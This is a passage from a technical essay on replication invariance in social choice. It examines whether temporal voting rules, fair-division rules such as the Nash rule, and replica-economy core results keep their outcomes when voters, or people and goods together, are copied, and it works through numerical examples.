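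The voters in this model need not be people. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a university could treat research, teaching and service as three "agents" whose utilities depend on whom it hires. If the university splits each aim into two indicators that always agree, neither rule's choice changes, provided all the aims have accrued some utility. Splitting only research this way would be partial duplication and could change whom the university hires.

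### Voters who have received nothing

Proportional Fair divides by accrued utility, so it needs a separate rule for voters who have accrued none. Freeman and colleagues give each of these voters a random weight whose main part is a random number between 0 and 1 multiplied by an infinitely large factor. Voters with positive accrued utility therefore matter only if the main parts leave a tie.

In the first round, every voter is at zero. With the options x, y and z from above and weights w₁ and w₂, the scores are 3w₁, 3w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The larger of the first two scores always exceeds the third, so the rule picks x or y. One voter is then still at zero and gets the other option in the second round. The resulting product is 9, which matches the best offline sequence. Greedy Nash starts with z because z lifts both voters above zero, and then every option leads to a product of 4.

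Greedy Nash sometimes does better than the other rule. Freeman and colleagues also tested both rules on data from twelve computer applications competing for two extra units of power over 497 rounds. Each achieved about 80% of the highest possible Nash welfare, with greedy Nash slightly ahead.

The set of options that Proportional Fair might choose is the same after copying. If an option wins in P with certain weights, it also wins in kP when every copy has the weight of its original, because every score is then k times as large. Conversely, if an option wins in kP with certain weights, it wins in P when each original voter has the average weight of their copies. Greedy Nash's set of possible choices also stays the same, because it depends only on which voters would have utility above zero and on the product of their utilities.

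But the odds can change. Suppose everyone is at zero, one voter wants a and two want b, and the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 (Freeman and colleagues do not specify a distribution). Option a wins if its supporter's number is greater than the sum of the other two voters' numbers.

| Supporters of a and b | Chance that a wins |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/6, or 16.7% |
| 2 and 4 | 29/360, or 8.1% |
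| 3 and 6 | 4.2% |

To calculate these chances, we replace each number w on b's side with 1 − w, which is also uniform. With one voter against two, a wins if three uniform numbers add up to more than 2. By symmetry, this is as likely as a sum below 1, which has probability 1/3! = 1/6. With two voters against four, a's chance of winning is the probability that six uniform numbers add up to less than 2, which is (2⁶ − 6)/6! = 29/360. As the number of copies grows, the average weight on each side settles near one half, so the larger side wins almost every time.

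Whether this violates homogeneity depends on what we count as the result. The set of possible choices is still {a, b}, but a lone supporter of a who cares about the odds would object to the doubling. Freeman and colleagues provide a method for finding the whole set. If we drew from it with equal probability, a would have a 1/2 chance at every size, but this ignores how many people want each option. If we instead let a voter drawn at random from those at zero decide, a would have a 1/3 chance at every size, in line with its share of the support.

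### Taking turns

Turn-based rules fail more clearly. In the round-robin method, which Conitzer and colleagues study as an offline rule, voters take turns in a fixed order, each picking an undecided round and deciding it, until no rounds are left. *The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023) also considers an online version, in which the voter whose turn it is decides the current round.

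Suppose two voters disagree in both of two rounds. If they take turns in the order 1, 2, each decides one round. If we add a twin of each voter and the order becomes 1, 1′, 2, 2′, voter 1 and their twin decide both rounds, and voter 2's side never gets its preferred outcome.

The order 1, 2, 1′, 2′ would avoid this. More generally, the result stays the same if the new order runs through all the original voters, then through one full set of copies, and so on. But in a real electorate the ballots do not show which voters are copies of each other, and nothing in the rule would put them in this order. Drawing the order at random does not solve the problem either. With two voters, each side always gets one decision, but when one copy of each is added, the first two people in the order are on the same side with probability 1/3.

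The problem arises because a turn cannot be divided. When there are more voters than rounds, some voters never get a turn, and a side's share of the turns depends on where its members happen to stand in the order.

### Leximin with rescaled utilities

Leximin's choice depends on the units in which voters report their utilities. Two versions correct for this by dividing each voter's utility by a fair share before applying leximin. Conitzer and colleagues use the round-robin share. With n voters, a voter's round-robin share is found by sorting the values of their favourite option in each round from highest to lowest and adding up every nth value. This sum is the utility the voter is guaranteed under the offline round-robin method if they come last in the order and get nothing from the rounds that other voters decide.

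Suppose voter 1's best values in four rounds are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and voter 2's are 5, 2, 2 and 2. With two voters, we add every second value, so the shares are 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4. If we copy each voter once, there are four voters and only the fourth value counts, so the shares are 1 and 2. Copying everyone has made voter 2's share twice voter 1's, although nobody's preferences have changed.

This can change the outcome. In the next example, each round offers an option a that only voter 1 values and an option b that only voter 2 values.

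| Round | Value of a to voter 1 | Value of b to voter 2 | Choice with two voters | Choice with four voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | a | a |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | a | b |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | b | b |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | b | b |

With two voters, the shares are equal and the rule applies leximin to the totals. The sequence a, a, b, b gives both voters 7, and every other sequence gives at least one voter less than 7.

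With four voters, the rule divides the totals of voter 1 and their twin by 1 and the totals of voter 2 and their twin by 2. The old sequence now has a lowest value of 7/2 = 3.5. The sequence a, b, b, b gives voter 1's type 4/1 = 4 and voter 2's type 9/2 = 4.5, so its lowest value is 4. No other sequence reaches 4, so the rule selects a, b, b, b, and voter 1's type loses the second round.

Kahana and Hazon divide by the proportional share instead. This share is Bᵢ/n, where Bᵢ is the total utility voter i would get by deciding every round alone. With kn voters, it becomes Bᵢ/(kn). Every rescaled utility is then k times as large as before, so leximin ranks the sequences in the same order. In the example, the shares fall from 5 and 5.5 to 2.5 and 2.75, and the rule chooses a, a, b, b both times.

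Their own reason for the change has nothing to do with copying. In one of their examples, there are two rounds and the same three options in each:

| Option | Round 1, voter 1 | Round 1, voter 2 | Round 2, both voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5,000 | 30 | 0 |
| b | 2,500 | 40 | 1 |
| c | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Choosing b twice gives the voters 2,501 and 41, both above their proportional shares of 2,500.5 and 25.5. But each voter's round-robin share is only 1, because the calculation skips the highest value. Leximin with this rescaling therefore chooses c in the first round and leaves voter 1 with 51.

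Rescaling by the proportional share finds a sequence that gives everyone their proportional share, if one exists. Otherwise, it gives everyone the largest possible fraction of that share. However, Kahana and Hazon prove that with three or more voters it does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the round-robin share. Someone concerned only with a fixed electorate could still prefer the round-robin version, but its decisions depend on the number of people in a way that is hard to defend.

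The two versions coincide if voters only rank the options and the rule converts the ranks into Borda points. In each round, all voters then have the same best value, so their shares are equal and both versions reduce to plain leximin, which is homogeneous.

### Perpetual voting rules

Lackner introduced the name "perpetual voting" for online rules that use approval ballots and consider past decisions. Most of the proposed rules give each voter a weight that depends on how they fared in earlier rounds, then choose the option whose supporters have the highest total weight. Lackner breaks ties by a fixed order of the options, and copying voters does not change that order.

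Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, define a simple class of these rules, in which a voter's new weight depends only on their old weight and on whether they approved the last decision. All the rules in this class are homogeneous, because copies always have the same weight as their original and every total therefore grows by the factor k. One example is Perpetual PAV, which gives a weight of 1/(s + 1) to a voter who has approved s earlier decisions.

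Even though these rules are homogeneous, changes to the agenda can affect their outcomes. Suppose five people want French food, three want Indian food, and they have had one French dinner. Under Perpetual PAV, the five have a weight of 1/2 each and the three have a weight of 1 each, so Indian wins by 3 to 2.5. If all eight had also approved an earlier decision on some other matter, the weights would be 1/3 and 1/2, and French would win by 1.67 to 1.5. Lackner regards this as a defect, because somebody could influence later decisions by adding uncontroversial items to the agenda.

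Perpetual Consensus avoids this problem. Its weights also depend on the number of voters, so it needs a separate check for homogeneity. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each decision, everyone's weight rises by 1, and the supporters of the winning option pay a total of n, in equal parts. Supporters whose weight is zero or less neither count nor pay. For the five friends, this works as follows:

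| Dinner | Weight of each French supporter | Weight of each Indian supporter | Total for French | Total for Indian | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Indian |
| 3 | 4/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3/2 | 2 | 3 | Indian |
| 5 | 5/3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | French |

After the fifth dinner all weights are back at 1. With ten friends, the rule deducts a total of 10 instead of 5 from the weights of the winning option's supporters, but there are twice as many of them. It still deducts 10/6 = 5/3 from each French supporter and 10/4 = 5/2 from each Indian supporter. The weights in the table therefore stay the same, the totals double and the winners do not change. The same argument works for any profile, because copying multiplies both n and the number of supporters who share the deduction by k.

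Sequential Phragmén, an online version of a method that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén proposed in the 1890s, passes for a different reason. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, describe it in terms of water. Each decision brings one unit of load, which the rule distributes among the option's supporters like water poured into a basin, so that it settles on those with the lowest load so far. The option with the lowest resulting water level wins. In symbols, the level for option c is the smallest value of

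(1 + total load of S)/(number of voters in S)

over all groups S of supporters of c.

For the first dinner, the level would be 1/3 for French and 1/2 for Indian, so French wins. For the second, it would be 2/3 for French and 1/2 for Indian, so Indian wins. With ten friends, all these levels are half as high. In general, if each copy's load is 1/k of the original voter's load in P, then spreading one unit over k copies of an option's supporters produces a level 1/k as high as in P. Since all loads start at zero, this relation holds in every round, and the order of the options stays the same.

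The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter one unit of money and charges n/T for each decision. In each round, it picks the option whose supporters can pay the price with the lowest maximum payment per person. Replacing each voter with k copies multiplies both the price and the number of people who share it by k, so each person pays the same amount as before. A fixed price would violate homogeneity, because twice as many voters could then pay for twice as many decisions.

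Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), the offline relative of Perpetual PAV, gives a voter who approves s decisions a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s and chooses the sequence with the highest total. It is homogeneous because it adds up a fixed function of each voter's utility. Finding the best sequence is computationally hard, so Chandak and colleagues also use a faster version that changes one decision at a time and stops when no change would raise the total by at least n/T². This version is also homogeneous, because copying each voter k times multiplies both the gain from a change and the threshold by k. A threshold that did not grow with n could break homogeneity, since copying would increase the gains but not the threshold.

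*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 1/(2T²), which depends only on the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are six voters and five rounds, with only the last decision still open. Three voters want a and have each approved three of the other decisions. The other three want b and have approved four, four and two of the other decisions. Switching from b to a gains 3 × 1/4 and loses 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/3, a net gain of 1/60. This is below the threshold of 1/50, so the rule may stop at b. Adding one copy of each voter doubles the net gain to 1/30, which is above the threshold, so the rule must choose a.

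### Guarantees for persons and for groups

A homogeneous rule can satisfy a guarantee that depends on the number of voters, such as the proportional share. Suppose two voters disagree in all of ten rounds, and each decision is worth 1 to the voter who gets their way. Each has a proportional share of 5, which rules out a split of nine decisions to one. With five copies of each voter, the share falls to one tenth of ten, or 1. The same nine-to-one split now gives every voter their proportional share, although half of them lose nine of the ten decisions.

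Lackner's bounds on dry spells, which are runs of rounds in which a voter approves none of the decisions, also depend on n. Perpetual Reset raises a voter's weight by 1 after each decision the voter doesn't approve and resets it to 1 after each decision the voter approves. Under this rule, every dry spell is shorter than 2n − 2 rounds, which is 8 rounds for five voters and 18 for ten.

Because Perpetual Reset is homogeneous, it makes the same decisions for five pairs of twins as for the five original voters, so the bound of 8 applies to all ten. The higher bound for ten voters is needed only because they may have ten different sets of ballots.

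One of Lackner's conditions does apply to groups. If each voter supports a single option that never changes, a group of s out of n voters should get its way in s of n rounds. We cannot test this condition by copying only the voters, because it applies only when there are as many rounds as voters. If we double the five friends, we also have to double the number of dinners.

More recent work states guarantees in terms of a group's share of the electorate. Suppose a group of s voters out of n agrees in t of the T rounds, meaning that in each of these rounds there is an option that all of them approve. Let ⌊ts/n⌋ be the group's share of these rounds, rounded down. Two of the main conditions are:

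- Proportional justified representation (PJR): at least ⌊ts/n⌋ decisions have the approval of somebody in the group.
- Extended justified representation (EJR): at least one member of the group approves ⌊ts/n⌋ decisions or more.

With five voters on each side and ten rounds, both conditions give each side five decisions, just as they did with one voter on each side. In general, a sequence satisfies PJR or EJR for kP exactly when it does for P. Each group in P corresponds to the group of all its copies in kP, which has the same share and approves the same decisions. A group in kP may contain only some of its members' copies, but adding the missing copies cannot reduce its claim and does not change which decisions its members approve. So a sequence that meets every claim in P also meets every claim in kP.

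Chandak and colleagues show that sequential Phragmén always satisfies PJR, and PAV always satisfies EJR. The Method of Equal Shares satisfies EJR for groups that agree in every round. It requires the number of rounds in advance, but not the future ballots. No online rule can satisfy EJR in full.

It matters that these conditions use t instead of T. Phillips and colleagues give an example with twelve voters and six rounds that shows why a group that agrees in only one round cannot claim a share of all the rounds. In the first round, three groups of four want different options, and in the other five rounds every voter wants something different. Any two members of the same group make up a sixth of the voters, so a claim based on all six rounds would entitle each such pair to one decision. Whichever group wins the first round, at least three voters in each of the other two groups then need a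 decision of their own, which would take six more rounds when only five are left.

Even with t, versions of EJR for ranked ballots are sometimes impossible to satisfy, according to *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026). The guarantees can also reduce total utility, and *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) finds that the effect of additional rounds on this loss depends on how strong the guarantee is.

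An approximate guarantee can depend on the number of voters. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, show that an online rule called Serial Dictator satisfies PJR up to an additive constant and gives no voter a reason to lie. If voters take turns in a fixed order, a group of s voters at the end of the order decides none of the first n − s rounds, although its proportional share of them is s(n − s)/n. That share is 1.2 decisions for a group of two among five voters, but 12 for a group of 20 among 50. This shortfall does not keep growing with the number of rounds, so it matters little in the long run, but the turns take ten times as long to even out when there are ten times as many voters.

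## Dividing goods: copying the people and the goods together

A shared decision can serve any number of people. If five friends choose an Indian restaurant, copies of them can eat there too, so copying the friends leaves their options unchanged. But water that one person drinks is no longer available to anyone else.

Suppose Kate and Leo divide 12 litres of water. Kate can use at most 4 litres, Leo can use any amount, and each person's utility is the number of litres they use. The Nash rule gives Kate 4 litres and Leo 8. If each of them gains an identical twin but the water stays at 12 litres, the rule gives everyone 3 litres, so the two Kates together get half of the water instead of a third. This is a sensible response to scarcity, so a test that copied only the people would penalise rules for the wrong reason. If the water doubles too, each Kate gets 4 litres and each Leo gets 8, as before.

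Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, therefore copy both. An instance I consists of some people, some goods and the value of each good to each person. Utilities are additive, so a bundle is worth the sum of its parts and half a good is worth half as much as the whole. The instance kI contains k copies of every person and every good. If A is an allocation of the goods in I, then kA gives each copy of a person the same bundle that the original has in A. A rule F is replication-invariant if

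A ∈ F(I) implies kA ∈ F(kI), for every instance I and every whole number k.

The definition doesn't require F(kI) and F(I) to be the same set, because kI also has allocations that treat two copies of the same person differently. This requirement corresponds to upward homogeneity in voting, where the original winners must keep winning. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) uses the name division invariance for the converse, which requires that if kA is chosen for kI, then A is chosen for I.

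### Averaging over the copies

For shared decisions, copying everyone k times doesn't change the Nash rule's choice, because it raises every product of utilities to the power k. With private goods, the proof needs another step because the copies of Kate may receive different bundles.

Suppose A has the largest product of utilities in I, but some allocation Z of kI has a larger product than kA. Pool the bundles that the k copies of Kate have in Z and give each copy an equal share of the pool. Do the same for everyone else. If the copies of one person had utilities u₁ to uₖ, each now has the average, and

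((u₁ + … + uₖ)/k)^k ≥ u₁ × … × uₖ,

because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The averaged allocation is therefore at least as good as Z. It also treats all copies of a person alike, so it has the form kB for some allocation B of I. The product for kB is the k-th power of the product for B, so B has a larger product than A, which is a contradiction.

Leximin passes by the same argument, since evening out the utilities of a person's copies never makes an allocation worse under leximin. The sum rule passes without averaging, because it gives each good to somebody who values it most, and copying does not change who that is.

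Averaging can require cutting goods into pieces. If the goods are indivisible, this step is unavailable and the Nash rule fails. Suppose two people both value four goods at 5, 3, 2 and 2. The best they can do is a product of 7 × 5 = 35, for example by giving one person the goods worth 5 and 2 and the other the goods worth 3 and 2. Two copies of this allocation have a product of 35² = 1,225. But the eight goods can also go to the four people as follows:

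| Person | Goods received | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2, 2 and 2 | 6 |

Utilities of 5, 6, 6 and 7 have a product of 1,260, compared with 1,225 for the original allocation's 5, 5, 7 and 7, so the Nash rule no longer chooses the original allocation. Leximin doesn't choose it either, because the lowest utilities are equal and the second-lowest is 6 rather than 5. The sum rule still passes the replication test.

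Dodgson's rule also fails because of whole numbers, but its rounding effect fades as the copies multiply, while the effect here persists however many copies there are. Perfect averaging would give everyone a utility of 6, but a person who holds a good worth 5 can only have a utility of 5 or 7.

### Group fairness

When goods are divisible, all three rules satisfy replication invariance, as do many others. Far fewer rules satisfy both replication invariance and group fairness, a condition that Conitzer, Freeman, Shah and Vaughan introduced in 2019.

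Suppose a group of people S could take the goods of another group T, which may overlap with S, and divide them among its own members. Since the groups may differ in size, the utility each member of S would get is multiplied by |S|/|T|, the size of S divided by the size of T. S has an objection if, after this scaling, none of its members would be worse off than they are now and at least one would be better off. An allocation is group fair if no group has an objection.

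Several familiar conditions are special cases:

- If S and T are single people, nobody may prefer another person's bundle to their own (envy-freeness).
- If S is one person and T is everyone, each of n people must get at least 1/n of their value for all the goods (proportionality).
- If S and T are both everyone, no other allocation may make someone better off and nobody worse off (Pareto efficiency).

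Freeman and colleagues prove that if a rule for divisible goods satisfies group fairness and replication invariance, it chooses only Nash allocations. These are the allocations with the largest product of utilities.

We can prove that Nash allocations are themselves group fair by giving each good g a price equal to the highest vᵢ(g)/Uᵢ, where vᵢ(g) is the good's value to person i and Uᵢ is that person's utility under the Nash rule. The rule gives a good only to people for whom this ratio is highest, since otherwise moving a little of it to someone with a higher ratio would raise the product of utilities. Everyone's bundle therefore costs exactly 1. If S had an objection, each member's new bundle would be worth at least |T|/|S| times their present utility, so it would cost at least |T|/|S|, and at least one bundle would cost more. The new bundles would then cost more than |T| in total, which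 is impossible because T's goods cost exactly |T|.

The sum and leximin rules fail group fairness. Suppose Kate values goods x and y at 3 and 1, and Leo values them at 4 and 12. The sum rule gives Leo both goods. If Leo's values are 2 and 6 instead, leximin gives Kate all of x and three sevenths of y. Each then has a utility of 3.43, but Leo would value Kate's bundle at 4.57. In both cases the Nash rule gives x to Kate and y to Leo.

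### An objection that needs more than two people

Suppose Kate values x and y at 3 and 1, and Leo values them at 1 and 3. The Nash rule gives each their favourite, so the product of their utilities is 3 × 3 = 9. Another allocation, A, gives Kate all of x and a tenth of y, and Leo the rest. Kate's utility is then 3.1 and Leo's is 2.7, so the product is 8.37.

With only two people, A is group fair. The table gives a member of S who would lose out in each case, even if that person took everything the group could get:

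| Group S | Whose goods S would divide | Member who loses out | Most they could get, after scaling | Utility in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Leo's | Kate | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Leo | Kate's | Leo | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Kate | everyone's | Kate | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 3.1 |
| Leo | everyone's | Leo | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 2.7 |
| both | Kate's | Leo | 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 | 2.7 |
| both | Leo's | Kate | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 3.1 |

That leaves the two of them dividing all the goods again. Kate would want at least three units of y for a unit of x, while Leo would give up at most a third of a unit of y for it, so no trade can help both.

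With 30 copies, let T be the 30 Kates and S be the same 30 Kates plus one Leo. The Kates' goods are 30 units of x and 3 units of y. Give each Kate one unit of x, worth 3, and give the Leo all 3 units of y, worth 9. The scaling factor is 31/30, so each Kate has 3 × 31/30 = 3.1, the same as in A. The Leo has 9.3 instead of 2.7, so S has an objection and 30A is not group fair.

The theorem's proof uses 30 copies here, but three are enough. Let S be three Kates and two Leos, and let T be two Kates and one Leo. T has 2 units of x and 1.1 units of y, so each Kate in S can have two thirds of a unit of x and each Leo can have 0.55 units of y. With the factor of 5/3, these shares are worth 3.33 to each Kate and 2.75 to each Leo, so all five people gain.

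Replication makes this possible by creating groups in new proportions. Let a be the Kates' share of the people in S, and b their share of those in T. After scaling, S has b units of x and 0.9 − 0.8b units of y per member. The Kates can keep their utility of 3.1 each by taking 3.1a/3 units of x. The rest is more than enough for the Leos if

(b − 3.1a/3) + 3(0.9 − 0.8b) > 2.7(1 − a),

which simplifies to a > 0.84b. The objection lasts until a reaches b, when S and T have the same mix of people. So S needs a share of Kates slightly below T's, between 84% and 100% of it. With one Kate and one Leo, the only possible shares are 0, 1/2 and 1, and no two of them are close enough. Two copies add 1/3 and 2/3, which still isn't enough. With three copies, S can be 60% Kates while T is two thirds Kates, and the ratio is 0.9.

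(Freeman and colleagues have a similar example, in which the first person gets a third of the other's favourite good. That is slightly too much, because the two people together already have an objection based on the first person's goods.)

### Why every other allocation fails

The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a replication-invariant rule chooses an allocation A that is not a Nash allocation. We can assume that A is efficient and gives everyone positive utility, since otherwise A already violates group fairness.

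Moving from A towards a Nash allocation raises the product. The move consists of transfers between pairs of people, so at least one small transfer X, from some person i to some person j, must raise the product on its own. In symbols,

vⱼ(X)/vⱼ(Aⱼ) > vᵢ(X)/vᵢ(Aᵢ without X),

where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two people's bundles. Shrink X until what i keeps is worth exactly k times as much to i as X, for some whole number k. Then X is worth more than 1/k of j's present utility to j.

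In kI, let each of the k copies of i give X to the same copy of j. Each copy of i loses 1/(k + 1) of their utility, and the scaling factor (k + 1)/k restores it exactly. The copy of j receives k transfers, which together are worth more than j's present utility. These k + 1 people therefore have an objection to kA, even though the rule must allow kA because it is replication-invariant.

The theorem is false without replication invariance. A rule could choose A for the instance with one Kate and one Leo and follow the Nash rule for every other instance. This rule would be group fair at every size, but it would stop choosing A once the people and goods were copied.

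Copying the people and the goods together leaves each person's preferences and the goods per head unchanged, so if A is fair for one pair, 30A should be fair for 30 pairs. An objection from some of those 60 people therefore counts against A too, though it may seem odd to judge a division between two people by the objections of people who don't exist. This argument seems persuasive for anyone who would take such an objection seriously in an actual population of 60. It gives someone who rejects group fairness itself no reason to accept the objection.

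Some well-known rules depend on rejecting it. Thomson describes an efficient rule that makes everyone indifferent between their bundle and the same fraction of all the goods. It belongs to a family known as egalitarian-equivalent rules. Sprumont and Zhou proved in 1999 that it is the only efficient rule that meets three conditions:

- Everyone does at least as well as with an equal share of every good.
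- The rule is replication-invariant.
- If some people's preferences change and the population changes too, the people unaffected by the change all gain or all lose together.

Suppose Kate still values x and y at 3 and 1, but Leo values both at 1. The Nash rule gives x to Kate and y to Leo, so Kate has 75% of her value for all the goods and Leo has 50% of his. The egalitarian-equivalent rule moves a fifth of x to Leo, which gives both 60%. This allocation is group fair with two people. With five copies of the people and goods, however, the five Leos and one Kate can object by dividing the Leos' goods among themselves. Values are scaled by 6/5 because six people share five people's goods. Each Leo keeps y, worth 1 × 6/5 = 1.2, the same as under the rule, and Kate gets a whole unit of x, worth 3 × 6/5 = 3.6 instead of 2.4. A supporter of the rule can answer that equal fractions matter more than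 what this mixed group could do.

### Fractional people and smaller groups

The theorem does not need replication if groups may contain fractions of people. In the first example, let T be Kate and S be Kate plus a thirtieth of Leo. If Kate keeps x, the factor of 31/30 again brings her utility to 3.1. The fraction of Leo needs only a thirtieth of 2.7, or 0.09, and gets a tenth of y, worth 0.31 after scaling. Freeman and colleagues prove that the allocations that withstand all such objections are exactly the Nash allocations. The fraction of Leo has no separate interests, so it is best understood as a shortcut for the calculation with 30 copies.

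They also consider a weaker form of group fairness, which allows objections only from groups no larger than the group whose goods they would use. They claim that the theorem then fails, and propose as a counterexample a rule that gives every good only one person values to that person, then divides the other goods by the Nash rule, ignoring what people have already received.

Suppose Mia, Ned and Olga all value a good g at 1, and only Mia values a second good h, also at 1. The Nash rule gives h to Mia and half of g to each of the others. The proposed rule gives Mia h and a third of g. This rule is not replication-invariant under the definition above. With two copies of each person and each good, both Mias value each copy of h, so there is no longer any good that only one person values. The rule then becomes the Nash rule, and the Mias lose their share of g.

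The theorem still holds after this weakening. With 31 copies of the Kate and Leo example, let T be 31 Kates, with 31 units of x and 3.1 units of y. Let S be 30 Kates and one Leo. The groups are the same size, so no scaling is needed. The 30 Kates share the x, which is worth 3 × 31/30 = 3.1 to each of them, and the Leo gets all the y, worth 9.3 to him. The same change works in the general proof, where one more copy of person i is added to T, so comparisons between groups of equal size are sufficient once there are enough copies.

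### Replica economies and the shrinking core

Economists were copying people and goods together long before this work on fair division. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth studied how competition narrows the bargains traders can strike. According to HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, he avoided the general problem by starting from a simple case and "continually introducing into the field additional competitors".

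In the modern version, each person starts with some goods of their own. *Core of a replica economy* (Border, 2006) defines the core as the set of allocations that no coalition can block. A coalition blocks an allocation if its members could all do better by trading only among themselves. A competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at common prices, is always in the core. In a small economy, the core usually contains other allocations too.

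Suppose Kate and Leo each start with half of x and half of y. An efficient allocation that gives Kate all of x and a share d of y is in the core of k copies exactly when d is at most 3/(8k + 1), if we consider only allocations that treat all copies of a person alike.

| Copies | Largest share of y that Kate can have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

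The allocation with a tenth of y for Kate is therefore in the core until there are four copies. Then three Kates and four Leos can block it. They start with 3.5 units of each good and can use 3.1 units of x to give the Kates the same utility as before. The remaining goods are worth 10.9 to the Leos, who now get 10.8 in total. By symmetry, the same limits apply to Leo's share of x, so the core shrinks towards the Nash allocation from both sides.

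Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result in 1963. Under standard conditions, the only allocations that remain in the core however many copies are made are competitive equilibria. In the version of the proof that Border presents, if no prices support an allocation, some weighted average of the trades that people would welcome uses fewer goods than are available. The weights can be fractions with a common denominator n. With enough copies, a coalition of n people with the right number of each type can then carry out the trades, so copying turns the fractions into whole numbers, as it does with Dodgson's rule.

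Replication matters to economists partly because competitive equilibrium assumes that people take prices as given. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, points out that individuals in a finite economy nearly always have some influence on prices. Replication reduces that influence by adding competitors without changing the mix of people or goods.

If everyone starts with an equal share of every good, the result is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. For divisible goods and additive utilities, this coincides with the Nash rule, as Conitzer and colleagues note. The prices in the proof of group fairness are the equilibrium prices, and everyone's budget is 1. The allocation that gives Kate a tenth of y cannot come from equal budgets. Kate would buy some of both goods only if x cost three times as much as y. With prices of 3 and 1, Kate's bundle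 would cost 3.1 and Leo's 0.9.

### How much of the theorem was already known

Freeman and colleagues mention earlier theorems that single out competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. To the best of their knowledge, these theorems apply only when preferences are strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either. Additive utilities don't meet this condition. For example, if two people each value two goods equally, giving them one good each is as good for both as giving each person half of each good.

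Border uses strict convexity to prove that copies of the same person receive the same bundle in every core allocation. Without this assumption, the core of kI may contain allocations that do not correspond to any allocation of I. A replication-invariant rule avoids this problem because by definition it chooses kA, which gives each copy of a person the same bundle.

Thomson states two of the results for convex preferences that need not be strictly convex, which include those given by additive utilities. If a replication-invariant rule always chooses from the core with equal initial shares, it chooses only competitive equilibria from equal incomes. The same is true if it always chooses allocations in which no group would prefer another group's goods, after adjusting for size. Both conditions follow from group fairness, so the theorem of Freeman and colleagues seems to follow largely from older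 results, though their proof for additive utilities is new and more direct.

A third result, by Thomson, assumes efficiency and the guarantee of at least an equal share. Freeman and colleagues describe replication invariance as the only other condition, but Thomson also assumes smooth preferences and consistency. Consistency means that if some people leave with their bundles, the rule may still choose the same bundles for those who remain. Efficiency, proportionality and replication invariance are not enough when utilities are additive. The allocation that gives Kate a tenth of y is efficient, proportional and even envy-free, and it remains so with any number of copies.

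Characterising a rule can require replication invariance even when the other conditions are demanding. Suppose a single divisible good is to be shared and everyone has an ideal amount of it, like Kate with the water. If there is too little, the uniform rule gives each person their ideal amount up to a common limit. If there is too much, it gives each person their ideal amount or a common minimum, whichever is larger. Thomson characterised this rule by efficiency, envy-freeness, a condition on changes in population and replication invariance. Klaus's *The Role of Replication-Invariance* settled an open question by showing that the last condition does not follow from the others.

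*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) characterises competitive equilibrium without copying, by replacing replication invariance with independence of lost bids. For goods, this means that lowering a person's value for something they don't receive leaves the allocation unchanged. Any efficient rule with this property must include the competitive allocations among its choices if it also treats equals equally or guarantees everyone the value of an equal share.

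### Indivisible goods and burdens

When goods cannot be divided, a lottery can divide the chances of getting them. In the example with goods worth 5, 3, 2 and 2, a coin toss can decide who gets the bundle worth 7 and who gets the bundle worth 5. Both people then have an expected utility of 6, and copying the people and goods doesn't change this. Since probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, the averaging argument applies to them as it does to divisible goods.

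Freeman and colleagues turn the Nash allocation for divisible goods into such a lottery. The lottery is group fair before the draw. After the draw, anyone below their proportional share could reach it with one more good. Any envy would disappear if the envious person gained one good and the person they envy lost one.

A stronger guarantee after the draw would be that removing one good from the other person's bundle always ends envy. But this can conflict with efficiency and proportionality. Suppose two people both value good A at 1 and value good B at 2 and 3 respectively. The stronger guarantee requires each to get one good. Efficiency, if it also rules out allocations that people could improve on by dividing a good, requires B to go to the second person. The first person then always gets 1, which is less than their proportional share of 1.5.

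Large replicas can also help when people own and trade indivisible goods. Such economies may have no allocation that every coalition accepts. *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies* (2015) shows that, under mild conditions, games with many players and relatively few types of player have allocations that nearly meet this standard.

The Nash rule has no direct counterpart for burdens such as chores. Suppose chore x takes Kate 3 units of effort and chore y takes her 1, while x takes Leo 1 and y takes him 3. Minimising the product of their efforts allows one of them to do both chores, because the other's effort is zero and so the product is zero. Maximising the product gives x to Kate and y to Leo, so each does the chore that is harder for them.

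Competitive equilibrium is replication-invariant for chores as well. Each chore carries a payment, and everyone has to earn the same amount with as little effort as possible. With equal payments, Kate does y and Leo does x, each with an effort of 1. If the people and chores are copied, everyone makes the same choices at the same payments. Freeman and colleagues note that the competitive rule's allocations of chores are group fair. They also extend their lotteries to chores, but they prove their uniqueness theorem only for goods.

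## Many small gains against one large loss

The rules so far choose an outcome or divide goods. Economists and philosophers also rank distributions, which are lists of how well off each person would be. Let u and w be two distributions for the same number of people, and let ku be the distribution in which each entry of u appears k times. A ranking is replication-invariant if

u is at least as good as w if and only if ku is at least as good as kw,

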